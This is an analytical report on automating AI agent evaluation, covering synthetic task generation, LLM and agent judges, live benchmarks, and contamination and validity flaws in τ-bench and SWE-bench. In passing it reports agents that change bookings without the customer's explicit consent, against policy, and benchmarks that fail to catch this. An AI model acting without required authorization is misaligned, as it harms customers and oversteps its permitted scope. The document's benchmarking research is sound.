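# Automating the evaluation of AI agents with synthetic tasks, live benchmarks and AI judges

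## Why are hand-built agent tests expensive and quick to go out of date?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, running code or operating software. Developers compare agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that every agent attempts under the same rules. Each task has an instruction, an environment and a way to decide success. The environment consists of the files, databases, websites or programs that the agent can read and change. A program called a verifier often decides success, for instance by running tests or comparing a database with its target state.

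People have written and checked most of these tasks by hand, usually with some help from software. In *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) listed this reliance on human work as one of the field's open problems and suggested two remedies. The first is synthetic tasks, which a language model or a program writes entirely or mostly. The second is automatic grading by either an LLM judge or an agent judge. An LLM judge is a language model that grades using only the material it is given, while an agent judge does its own checks, such as opening files or running code, before grading. The survey also described a trend towards live benchmarks, whose maintainers keep replacing or adding tasks.

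### One airline booking

A single task shows what these methods would replace. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the first airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly from New York to Seattle.

A second language model simulates the user, Mia, following an instruction that the agent never sees. Mia wants a one-way economy flight on May 20, not before 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and she wants the cheapest option. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She wants to pay with two travel certificates. If only one is allowed, she wants to use the larger one and put the rest on her card ending in 7447.

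The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy. A booking can use at most one certificate, a gold member in economy checks three bags free, and the agent must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach it only through a fixed set of tools, six of which write to it.

Yao and colleagues show a run in which an agent built on GPT-4o looks up Mia's profile and finds two direct flights, both leaving by six in the morning. The simulated user rejects both. The agent searches again and finds four routes through Atlanta. Two leave in the evening and cost $255 and $261. Mia chooses the cheaper one and asks to use both her certificates. The agent explains that she can use only one, then books the flight with the $250 certificate and charges the remaining $5 to her card.

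The task's author has written down in advance the one booking that should result, with its flights, payments and bags. The verifier now checks whether the final database is identical to the one this booking produces. The conversation can take any course, but an agent that picked the $261 route or charged Mia for a bag would score 0. If a customer also needs information, a second check looks for the required text in the agent's replies. The task's score is the product of the two checks, so it is always 0 or 1. The method is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by acting without asking for confirmation.

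Because the simulated user phrases things differently each time, repeating a task can also measure consistency. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs. If it succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. They average this estimate over tasks. Six successes in eight runs give 75% for k = 1 but 21% for k = 4. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored about 61% for k = 1 and under 25% for k = 8.

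### Where the human work goes

Comparing databases works only if the instruction allows exactly one correct outcome. Without the clause about the larger certificate, the simulated user might pick either one, and an agent that made no mistakes would fail in some runs. Most of the labor goes into removing such ambiguities.

Yao and colleagues first designed the database layout, tools and policies by hand. GPT-4 then wrote most of the code that fills the databases with invented records, and they corrected that code. For each task, they wrote an instruction, let an agent attempt it, read the trajectory (the full record of the agent's messages, actions and observations) and clarified the wording, repeating the process until they saw no ambiguity left. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely or never solved. They read 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced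 four to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction.

Checking continued after the benchmark was published. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two separate manual reviews of the airline tasks, one by Amazon's AGI group. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, used a release of the successor benchmark that included more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks.

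Published accounts of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, give the number of people and reviews involved but not the hours or dollars. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of developers involved at 93. At three reviews per candidate, there were 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept. Assuming half an hour each, they would have taken about 2,500 hours. This covers only the checking, since the problems and their tests already existed in public code repositories.

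Running a finished test is a separate expense that recurs with every new model. In τ-bench retail, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user, or about $70 for one pass through all 115 tasks. They report a total of around $200, which fits three passes better than one. Measuring pass^8 takes at least eight passes, which would cost roughly $560 at those prices. No one has to grade the results by hand. Yao and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade, accepting slow, careful annotation in exchange for fast evaluation.

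A program can reduce the writing by assembling tasks from parts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a telecom help desk, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Each part has a function that creates a fault, the tool calls that fix it, and an assertion that tests whether the fix worked. The program combined parts from 15 groups, taking at most one from each, into 2,285 tasks. For each task, it confirmed that the listed fixes lead to the required state and that the problem persists until all of them are in place. The benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114 of these tasks.

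Barres and colleagues also tied the simulated customer closely to the environment, so its tools and the state of the mock phone limit what it can do. They credit this for the simulated customer's lower error rate, which was 16%, compared with 40% in τ-bench retail. People still had to revise the parts, the tools and the policy by hand. Language models have since written further extensions of the benchmark.

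### How a fixed test loses its value

Even after all this work, a test stays useful for only a limited time. Scores can reach saturation, where the best agents score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, can let the model recall answers instead of solving the tasks. Tasks can also contain errors, which matter more as agents improve because the broken tasks make up a growing share of those still unsolved.

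SWE-bench Verified has suffered from all three. Each task gives the agent a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the repair. The agent's change must pass hidden tests, some of which come from the original human fix. OpenAI, which produced the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains.

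Its staff had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the pylint project import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description didn't specify. One task from the sympy project describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

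OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that models failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the 362 tasks outside that sample are all sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its own machines.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, while a judge model rated how much task-specific detail they revealed. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini could do so when given only a task's identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

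In the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9% and called the Verified set saturated. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, only about 30 remained unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible as described. The model may have guessed what some of the hidden tests checked for, or it may have remembered solutions. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that OpenAI judged nearly impossible, in one case while recalling the software's release notes.

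Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed code changes that had passed the automatic tests, and would not have merged many of them. Maintainers can reject a change for reasons other than a wrong result, so these rejections don't translate directly into an error rate, but they do mean that a pass is weaker evidence of usable work than it looks.

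OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement because its tasks were longer and more realistic. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, reported that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

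### Human authorship is no guarantee

Purpose-built tasks can be flawed too, not just SWE-bench tasks, whose tests were originally written to check one particular repair. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive score indicates success. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, and seven fell short on outcome validity.

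Their most striking example is τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. An agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, ahead of the GPT-4o agent's 35%. The score therefore does not distinguish an agent that understood the rules from one that never read the message. Subtracting 38 points from every score would not fix this, because a working agent can fail these tasks by giving in to the customer. A trial run with a do-nothing agent exposes the problem and costs almost nothing.

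Tasks that were sound on release can also break later. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a test of computer use. This lowered one agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points.

A valid task is one that a capable agent can solve as stated, with scoring that accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. Careful people with time and money have repeatedly failed to produce sets of such tasks, which should inform how much we expect from automated methods. In 2025, Yehudai and colleagues argued that human annotation is resource-intensive and soon outdated, and that synthetic tasks and agent judges could bring "continuous, fine-grained, and cost-effective assessment". They also warned that general-purpose judges lack clear guarantees of quality.

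The 2026 revision of Yehudai, Eden and colleagues' *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* keeps the complaint and both remedies under that heading but drops the closing promise, and now says that synthetic data "may" address the problem. In a separate discussion of how benchmark builders collect data, the survey describes a tension between human annotation, which protects validity, and automation, which provides scale. It calls for methods that automate the work "without compromising its quality". It also observes that current evaluation frameworks do not account for the cost of the evaluation itself, especially when expensive LLM judges read many trajectories. Automation may therefore move part of the expense from building a test to running it.

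The change of tone seems right, because a generator that produces thousands of tasks at SWE-Bench Pro's error rate would only produce broken tests faster, and a judge that shares the blind spots of the agents it grades would approve their mistakes. Any automated method needs both valid tasks and correct grades.

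## Can language models write valid and useful agent tests?

The simplest starting point for generating tasks automatically is the material a company already gives its agent. In *IntellAgent*, Levi and Kadar (2025) gave GPT-4o the policy document and database layout from each of τ-bench's two domains and had it write 1,000 scenarios per domain. GPT-4o lists the rules in the policy, rates the difficulty of each, and scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. A program then walks at random from rule to rule, favoring likely pairs, until the difficulties add up to a preset level. GPT-4o turns the rules on that path into a customer request and writes the matching database records. In one scenario, a customer named Emma Jones asks to change her address and, partway through, asks for details of her spouse's order, which the agent must refuse to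 give.

GPT-4o also plays the customer and grades the conversation rule by rule. This grading catches agents that act without the customer's consent, an error that τ-bench's comparison of databases misses. All the tested models had trouble following the rules on consent.

Across six models, success rates on the generated scenarios correlated with τ-bench scores at 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail. The scenarios therefore separate strong models from weak ones roughly as τ-bench does. But with only six models the estimates are imprecise, and by the author's calculation the 95% interval around 0.92 runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't rule out invalid tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are broken and every agent fails them, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the correlation doesn't change.

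A high correlation also doesn't make the generated tests reliable for comparing models with similar scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 18 points on τ-bench retail but by only 3 on the generated retail scenarios. An obvious possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, played the customer and graded the agents, although Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose by just as many points as GPT-4o's from τ-bench to the generated scenarios.

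### Building a task backwards from its tool calls

Levi and Kadar did not report how many of their scenarios were valid. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explicitly aimed for validity, difficulty and coverage (the variety of tool-use patterns in a test). People who start from a story tend to reuse the same few combinations of tools, so the TASTE method first samples a sequence of tool calls and then has a language model write a story that requires it.

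The sampler is a trigram model, in which the chance of each tool depends on the two tools before it. It keeps two tables of counts, C⁺ and C⁻. Gemini-3-Flash labels each sampled sequence as plausible or implausible and, if implausible, points to the calls at fault. All trigrams from plausible sequences go into C⁺, while only trigrams ending in a faulty call go into C⁻. For a tool t after context c, with M tools available and the settings that Keren and colleagues used:

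S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + 0.1) / (C⁺(c) + 0.1 × M)

P(t | c) ∝ (S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c))^r

C⁺(c) is the total count for that context, and S⁻ is the same fraction computed from C⁻. The 0.1 keeps a combination that has never occurred from having zero probability. The exponent r starts at 3 and decays towards 1, so the sampler favors well-supported patterns early on and explores more later.

An invented example shows why the model divides by S⁻. Suppose there are 10 tools, and the context is looking up a reservation and then canceling it. In plausible sequences, 8 of 19 continuations issue a certificate and 1 changes the flights, perhaps on another booking. In implausible sequences, none of 9 continuations issues a certificate and 8 change the flights. The plausible counts alone would favor the certificate by about 7 to 1. Dividing by S⁻ raises the ratio to about 600 to 1.

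After 3,000 attempts, the sampler produced tool sequences that Gemini-3-Flash accepted 86.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for sequences of randomly picked tools. Gemini-3-Flash had also labeled the sampler's training data, so this result shows that the sampler learned to produce sequences this judge accepts, which may differ from sequences that make sense.

The next step draws 2,000 different sequences and groups them by edit distance, which measures how much one sequence must change to become another. Replacing a tool with a similar one, such as the search for direct flights with the search for one-stop flights, counts as 0.33. Replacing a tool that reads with one that writes counts as 1, as does adding or removing a call. The method forms as many groups as the original benchmark has tasks and keeps the most central sequence from each.

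Gemini-3-Flash then writes a customer instruction and the database records for each sequence. A program confirms that the records exist and that the intended calls run without errors, and a language model compares the instruction with the policy. Finally, an agent attempts the task with the intended tool calls as hints. The calls are shuffled and about 30% of their arguments are hidden, so the agent has to get the missing arguments from the simulated user and the database. If it reaches the target state, the task counts as solvable. Failed drafts go back for repair.

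Writing a story around a fixed sequence can produce customers who behave oddly. One retail customer asks for the list of product categories three times, and the third time claims to have closed it by accident.

The last step, hardening, uses Gemini-3-Pro to make the customer less helpful and plant decoys in the database, while the correct tool calls stay the same. In the easy version of one airline task, the customer, Liam Cohen, supplies both reservation numbers and asks for a $50 certificate. In the hardened version, he tells the agent to find the numbers itself, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file and demands $150. He also has a second, similar booking to Newark. The hinted attempt must also succeed on the hardened task, or a milder version replaces it.

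The result is τᶜ-Bench, with 278 tasks across the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-Bench. Generating it cost $725, or about $2.60 per task.

### What the solvability check lets through

Keren and colleagues tested the hinted attempt on the original human-written tasks, using a later corrected release to determine which were invalid. On the retail tasks, precision (the share of passed tasks that were valid) was 0.97 and recall (the share of valid tasks that passed) was 0.83. On the airline tasks, precision was 1.0 and recall was 0.75.

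This report's own calculation suggests that precision was high largely because few of the tasks were invalid. The retail set had 86 tasks, 9 of them invalid. A recall of 0.83 means that about 64 of the 77 valid tasks passed. If those 64 were 97% of all passes, about 66 tasks passed in total, including about 2 of the 9 invalid ones (22%). At the same rates, if half of 1,000 generated tasks were invalid, about 415 valid and 111 invalid tasks would pass, and precision would fall to about 0.79. Nine tasks are too few to estimate the 22% reliably, and none of the 8 invalid airline tasks passed. Still, the near-perfect precision may not carry over to generated tasks, and Keren and colleagues do not report how many first drafts were invalid.

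The hints also hide instructions that allow more than one correct outcome, the flaw that took τ-bench's builders the most work to remove. An agent that sees most of the intended arguments can settle on the intended reading, but without hints it may choose another reasonable one and fail. Hardening makes this worse because it deliberately makes the customer vague.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, used stricter checks on generated computer-use tasks, though they built the tasks for training agents. Agents based on three models made six attempts at each task, half with hints, and at least one attempt had to succeed. The scoring program had to agree with both an LLM judge and an agent judge on all six. It also had to reject the untouched starting state, which would catch tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, like those in τ-bench. Keren and colleagues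 list no such check, although it takes almost no computation. The full set of checks takes a lot: 53% of candidates passed, and the generating model read about 70 million tokens per task.

### A harder test is not necessarily a better one

Keren and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 on a corrected version of τ²-Bench to 0.28–0.61 on τᶜ-Bench. The 0.28 is a pass^3 score. On single attempts, the new scores range from 0.34 to 0.61, and the old range omits a score of 0.72 on the airline tasks.

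Broken tasks would also lower scores, so Keren and colleagues manually examined the 15 tasks that no combination of agent and simulated user solved. They judged all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the agents. This is good evidence that the most suspicious tasks are sound, and human-written benchmarks have often done worse on the same check. Some of the other 263 tasks, which at least one combination solved, may still reject correct results or accept wrong ones.

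Even if every task is valid, the test is more useful only if it distinguishes between agents. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst agents, calculated from the single-attempt scores that Keren and colleagues reported.

| Domain | Simulated user | τ²-Bench, corrected | τᶜ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 23 | 51 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 46 | 46 |
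| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 45 | 32 |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 31 | 22 |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 55 | 45 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 66 | 30 |

The gap between agents grew in one setting and shrank in four, so the new tasks mostly separate current agents less well. They do leave room for better agents to improve, which matters when a benchmark is close to saturation. The gap also shrank when Keren and colleagues applied the method to AppWorld, where agents write code that operates everyday apps. Four agents were 46 points apart on 24 of the original tasks and 10 points apart on 50 hardened ones, with one run each.

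The ranking can also depend on which model plays the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beats Gemini-3-Flash 0.49 to 0.34 when Gemini-3-Flash simulates the customer, but loses 0.34 to 0.56 when GPT-5.2 does. With 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 0.07, so the first gap could easily be due to chance, though the second is less likely to be. On the original airline tasks, Gemini-3-Flash scored higher with either model as the customer. Anyone using τᶜ-Bench airline to choose between these two models would need to know which simulated customer resembles their customers, but the experiments don't compare either with real ones.

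The effect of hardening also depends on which model does it. Hardening by Gemini-3 lowered two agents' success rates by 36–55%, compared with 16–37% for GPT-5.2, so Keren and colleagues chose Gemini-3. The comparison doesn't show whether the lower scores came from more demanding tasks or just more obstructive customers.

A better argument for τᶜ-Bench is that its tasks cover more combinations of tools. The intended solutions to its airline tasks contain 133 different pairs of consecutive tools, compared with 20 for the original tasks. Part of the increase comes from length, since the average solution grew from about 3 calls to 11. But the shortest successful runs by agents show a similar variety, so agents also make the extra calls when they complete the tasks.

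### Do generated tests favor the model that wrote them?

Gemini models wrote, checked and hardened τᶜ-Bench, but this did not obviously help Gemini-3-Flash and may have hurt it. With Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated user, Gemini-3-Flash's own score fell by 39–53% depending on the domain, compared with 14–36% for GPT-5.2 and 11–19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Qwen-32B, which is not a Gemini model, lost 74% on the airline domain, so a large drop is not necessarily a penalty for being a Gemini model. There is also no matching set of tasks written by another company's model to compare against.

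Direct evidence that models write tests that favor themselves comes from simpler tests than those used for agents. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then grade all three models' translations into English. On average over four languages, each model ranked itself first. They then replaced the model's grading with an independent scoring program to isolate the effect of writing the passages. A model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own passages than on the other models' passages. When it also graded, the advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places. Each model tends to repeat its own phrasing and translates that phrasing better than its rivals do. The study used languages the models handle less well because the differences between models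 almost vanish in widely used languages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to English.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models do better on tests they write themselves mainly because of wrong answer keys, a cause that matters more for agents. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make it again when taking the test. In the study, seven models wrote mathematics and language-understanding questions with answers. Each model's score was divided by the group's average, and the result was compared with the same ratio on a human-made test. The ratio was 0.103 higher on models' own mathematics questions and 0.058 higher on their own language questions. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the measured effect in mathematics and 80% in language. Having several models write questions, rephrase each other's and correct each other's answers brought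 the bias close to zero.

Neither experiment involved agents, but the same mechanism could apply because the target state in an agent task is also an answer key. If a model misreads a refund rule while writing a task, a checking agent from the same family may misread it the same way and approve the task. An agent from another company that followed the rule correctly would then fail. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest using different model families to write and check tasks, which is a simple precaution.

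### Aiming for the right difficulty

Asking a model for a hard task does not reliably produce one. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measured how many turns, or rounds of commands, a terminal task needs. The researchers told agents they had a limited number of turns and found the smallest limit under which one still passed. Of 296 solved tasks from four generated datasets, 94% needed at most three turns. Tasks in human-made datasets needed nearly as few. The generating model's difficulty labels barely correlated with pass rates (−0.07 to −0.11), compared with −0.46 for ratings by the people who wrote one benchmark.

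Huang and colleagues produced deeper tasks by having an agent carry out each stage in real software before writing it down, and build the stage around something that went wrong. Their 105 tasks cost about $1.08 each, excluding evaluation. Six models scored from 17% to 47%, so the tasks distinguish between agents. When Huang and colleagues removed the key step from the reference solution, the checks rejected the result in 598 of 604 cases, which is direct evidence that the scoring catches at least one kind of wrong result.

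Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, turned task writing itself into a test. An agent gets an existing task and records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and has 45 minutes to write one new task. The purpose is to produce training material for that model. The score is a product:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if a judge finds any of eight defects, such as a verifier that never checks the result, an answer the agent can read without doing the work, or a copy of the original with new names. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task between one and four times in six attempts, and 0 if not. Quality measures what share of the decisions the target model got wrong, or could have, also appear in the new task. A task that includes 60% of them gets the full score, because one that includes them all is usually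 a copy.

Five agents wrote 48 tasks each, and none scored above 0.20. Difficulty was the main obstacle, because only 15–25% of the tasks fell in the required range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing tasks for itself, had the most tasks in that range but scored lowest, because 7 of those 12 tasks had a disqualifying defect. The gate penalizes staying close to the original, which is an easy way to match its difficulty.

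The best agent, Kimi K3, raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes. An agent can find out how hard a draft task is for the target model only by running that model on it and adjusting the draft, which takes time. With more time, the agent produced more usable tasks at nearly the same cost per task ($11.88 and $12.62, excluding the target model's runs and the judging). This result covers only one agent and 24 original tasks.

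The gate applies equally to evaluation, where a leaked answer or a verifier that checks nothing is just as harmful. The difficulty range does not carry over, because a target model learns little from a task it never solves, but that task can be valuable in a benchmark if someone shows that it is solvable. A benchmark also needs tasks at several levels of difficulty to distinguish among weak agents as well as among strong ones. The quality term applies only partly. Covering varied decisions is useful, but building a test around one model's known weaknesses would put that model at a disadvantage when it is compared with others.

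### Writing the scoring as well

All these methods require someone to decide first what counts as success. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that decision too. Their system, EvalAgent, is a coding assistant supplied with instructions, code templates and a way to look up current software documentation. It reads an agent's source code and trajectories, chooses what to measure, and writes test cases and scoring code.

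Zhou and colleagues tested EvalAgent on 20 agents, each with a general and a specific request. They counted an evaluation as usable if its code ran the first time and gave meaningful results rather than constant scores or made-up data. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.5% of evaluations were usable with a single prompt and 65% with EvalAgent. The single prompt is a weak baseline, however. The coding assistant reached 60% when it saw only the source code, though some of those evaluations ran on placeholder code instead of the agent's real behavior. It reached 30% with trajectories and a planning step but none of EvalAgent's additions. EvalAgent dropped to 20% without the documentation lookup, so much of its advantage comes from calling software libraries correctly.

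Its metrics were better too. To evaluate a travel planner, the plain assistant once wrote a metric that searched for 30 action verbs, so an itinerary saying that the museum was closed scored as well as a detailed visit plan. Three experts compared plans, metrics and code, and preferred EvalAgent's to those of the assistant with a planning step in 79.5% of comparisons. Nobody measured how often the resulting grades were right. For 17 of the 20 agents, EvalAgent's code used an LLM judge for some or all of the scoring, so an evaluation can count as usable and still grade the agent wrongly.

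## Do live benchmarks stay fresh without losing comparability?

Once a generated task is published, it can end up in training data like any other text. Live benchmarks deal with this by changing the tasks. Some maintainers release new versions periodically, some keep collecting tasks from new real-world material, and some ask about events that haven't happened yet. All three approaches make it harder to compare scores from different dates.

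### New versions of an old test

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call tools correctly. According to Yehudai and colleagues, its first version used synthetic data, simple one-step requests and rule-based grading. As a hypothetical example, if a user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, the grader only has to check that the model chose the weather function and filled in "Oslo" and "Celsius". The second and third versions added organizational tools, conversations over several turns and multi-step logic. A user might now ask the model to move a file and, a turn later, to rename it, which the model can do correctly only if it has kept track of where the file went.

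New versions mainly address saturation, and they let maintainers repair errors. They do little about contamination, because each version is fixed once it is released. People also have to design each one. The survey also counts the successive SWE-bench sets as live in this sense. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose rapidly, which shows that a new version can help only briefly. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so a drop from 90% on single calls to 60% on long conversations doesn't mean that a model has become worse.

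### From a bug report to a checked task

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of software repair tasks. The pipeline starts with a bug report on GitHub and the pull request, or proposed code change, that resolved it. A program keeps the pair if the project is mostly Python and has a permissive license, and if the change was merged, touches 1 to 15 files and includes tests. The program then separates the fix, which becomes the reference solution, from the tests, which become the verifier. About 153,400 of 450,000 pull requests passed these filters.

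The software also has to run. A language model reads the project's setup files, writes up to three installation recipes and uses the error messages to revise the ones that fail. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of projects. Finally, a program runs the tests with and without the fix. At least one test must fail without the fix, and every test must pass with it. The installation and testing stages rejected 86% of the candidates, leaving 21,336 tasks.

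*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline, in which an agent installs the software by trying commands. A modified package index offers the agent only the versions that existed when the bug was still open. The first release had 1,319 tasks from less than 16 months of bug reports, or a little over 80 per month. By comparison, according to the paper, 68 experts needed about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks in an earlier benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench.

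Running the tests shows that they pass the human fix and fail the broken code, but not that they would accept a different correct fix or that the bug report contains enough information. OpenAI found problems of both kinds in SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human reviewers' labels to predict whether the tests were fair and the bug report was clear. It was right about the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. For the bug report it was right 79% of the time, against 80% for the same baseline. The model is a poor substitute for the reviewers, and SWE-rebench's description of its method acknowledges that some tasks may not be solvable.

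The public SWE-rebench leaderboard uses far fewer tasks than the pipeline produces. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, built without manual verification, but the February 2026 leaderboard has 57. For some tasks, the leaderboard's maintainers began that month to supply the names of functions that the tests call. This deals with the kind of flaw that made correct fixes fail in SWE-bench Verified.

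The leaderboard also marks any score on tasks older than the model. Even on new tasks, the human fix is already public when the agent starts work, so an agent with web access could look it up. The maintainers turn off web search for the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Junie, another commercial agent, has no such setting, so they checked by hand that the tasks did not rely on searches beyond the original code repository.

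### Are the new tasks harder, or had models seen the old ones?

Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks, using the same settings. The agent solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark.

The gap has other possible explanations. People removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but not from SWE-bench-Live. Scores also depend heavily on the size of the fix. The agent solved 48% of the new tasks whose reference fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or over a hundred lines. A benchmark with more small fixes would produce a much higher score even if no model had seen any of its tasks.

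Most of the SWE-bench-Live tasks were public before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. If being on GitHub were enough to raise scores, the agent should have done better on bugs from early 2024 than on bugs from 2025, but its success rate showed no clear trend over the five quarters. But a famous benchmark may appear in training data far more often than an ordinary bug report, so training data could still have raised scores on SWE-bench Verified.

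Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent solved 23.0% of new tasks from projects used in SWE-bench and 18.9% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller. They read this as further evidence of overfitting, but the difference could easily be chance. The first group has only 216 tasks, and a difference of four points is about 1.3 standard errors.

Badertdinov and colleagues compared two batches of tasks from the same pipeline, one from January 2025 and one from March and April. Nine of 13 model configurations scored higher on the newer batch, and only GPT-4.1 fell noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The seven models they also compared on SWE-bench Verified all scored lower on the new tasks than on that benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3-0324 dropping from 39.7% to 21.3%. The large gap appears only when people selected the older set, which suggests that selection accounts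 for much of it. Memory probably contributes too, because some models can recite fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

In *FutureEval*, the forecasting site Metaculus has AI systems forecast open questions and scores each forecast once the outcome is known. Metaculus runs major models with one fixed prompt, and developers enter their own bots in a $50,000 tournament every four months. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions.

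The answers can't leak beforehand because they don't exist yet. For example, no training set, stolen file or search engine can contain Tesla's deliveries for a quarter that hasn't ended. A bot can still copy someone else's forecast, though. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of another forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

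Saturation also works differently in forecasting benchmarks. Some events are close to chance, which limits how well anyone can predict them, but nobody knows where that limit lies. Errors are still possible when a question's wording allows two outcomes, and people have to settle those cases. Professional forecasters also have to make new forecasts every season.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where 0 means equal performance. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove equal skill. If Wilson used a standard test, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the results are compatible with a lead of roughly 6 points for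 either side, but not with a gap of 20.

The tie also applies only to a team of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

This design suits few other skills because it needs a public outcome that arrives soon and doesn't depend on the agent. When an agent repairs a program or changes a flight booking, it produces the result itself, so there is no later event to check it against. Even forecasting questions must resolve while people still use the models being compared. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, praises Metaculus for keeping its human comparison fresh but points out that its questions are all short-term.

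### Comparing March with June

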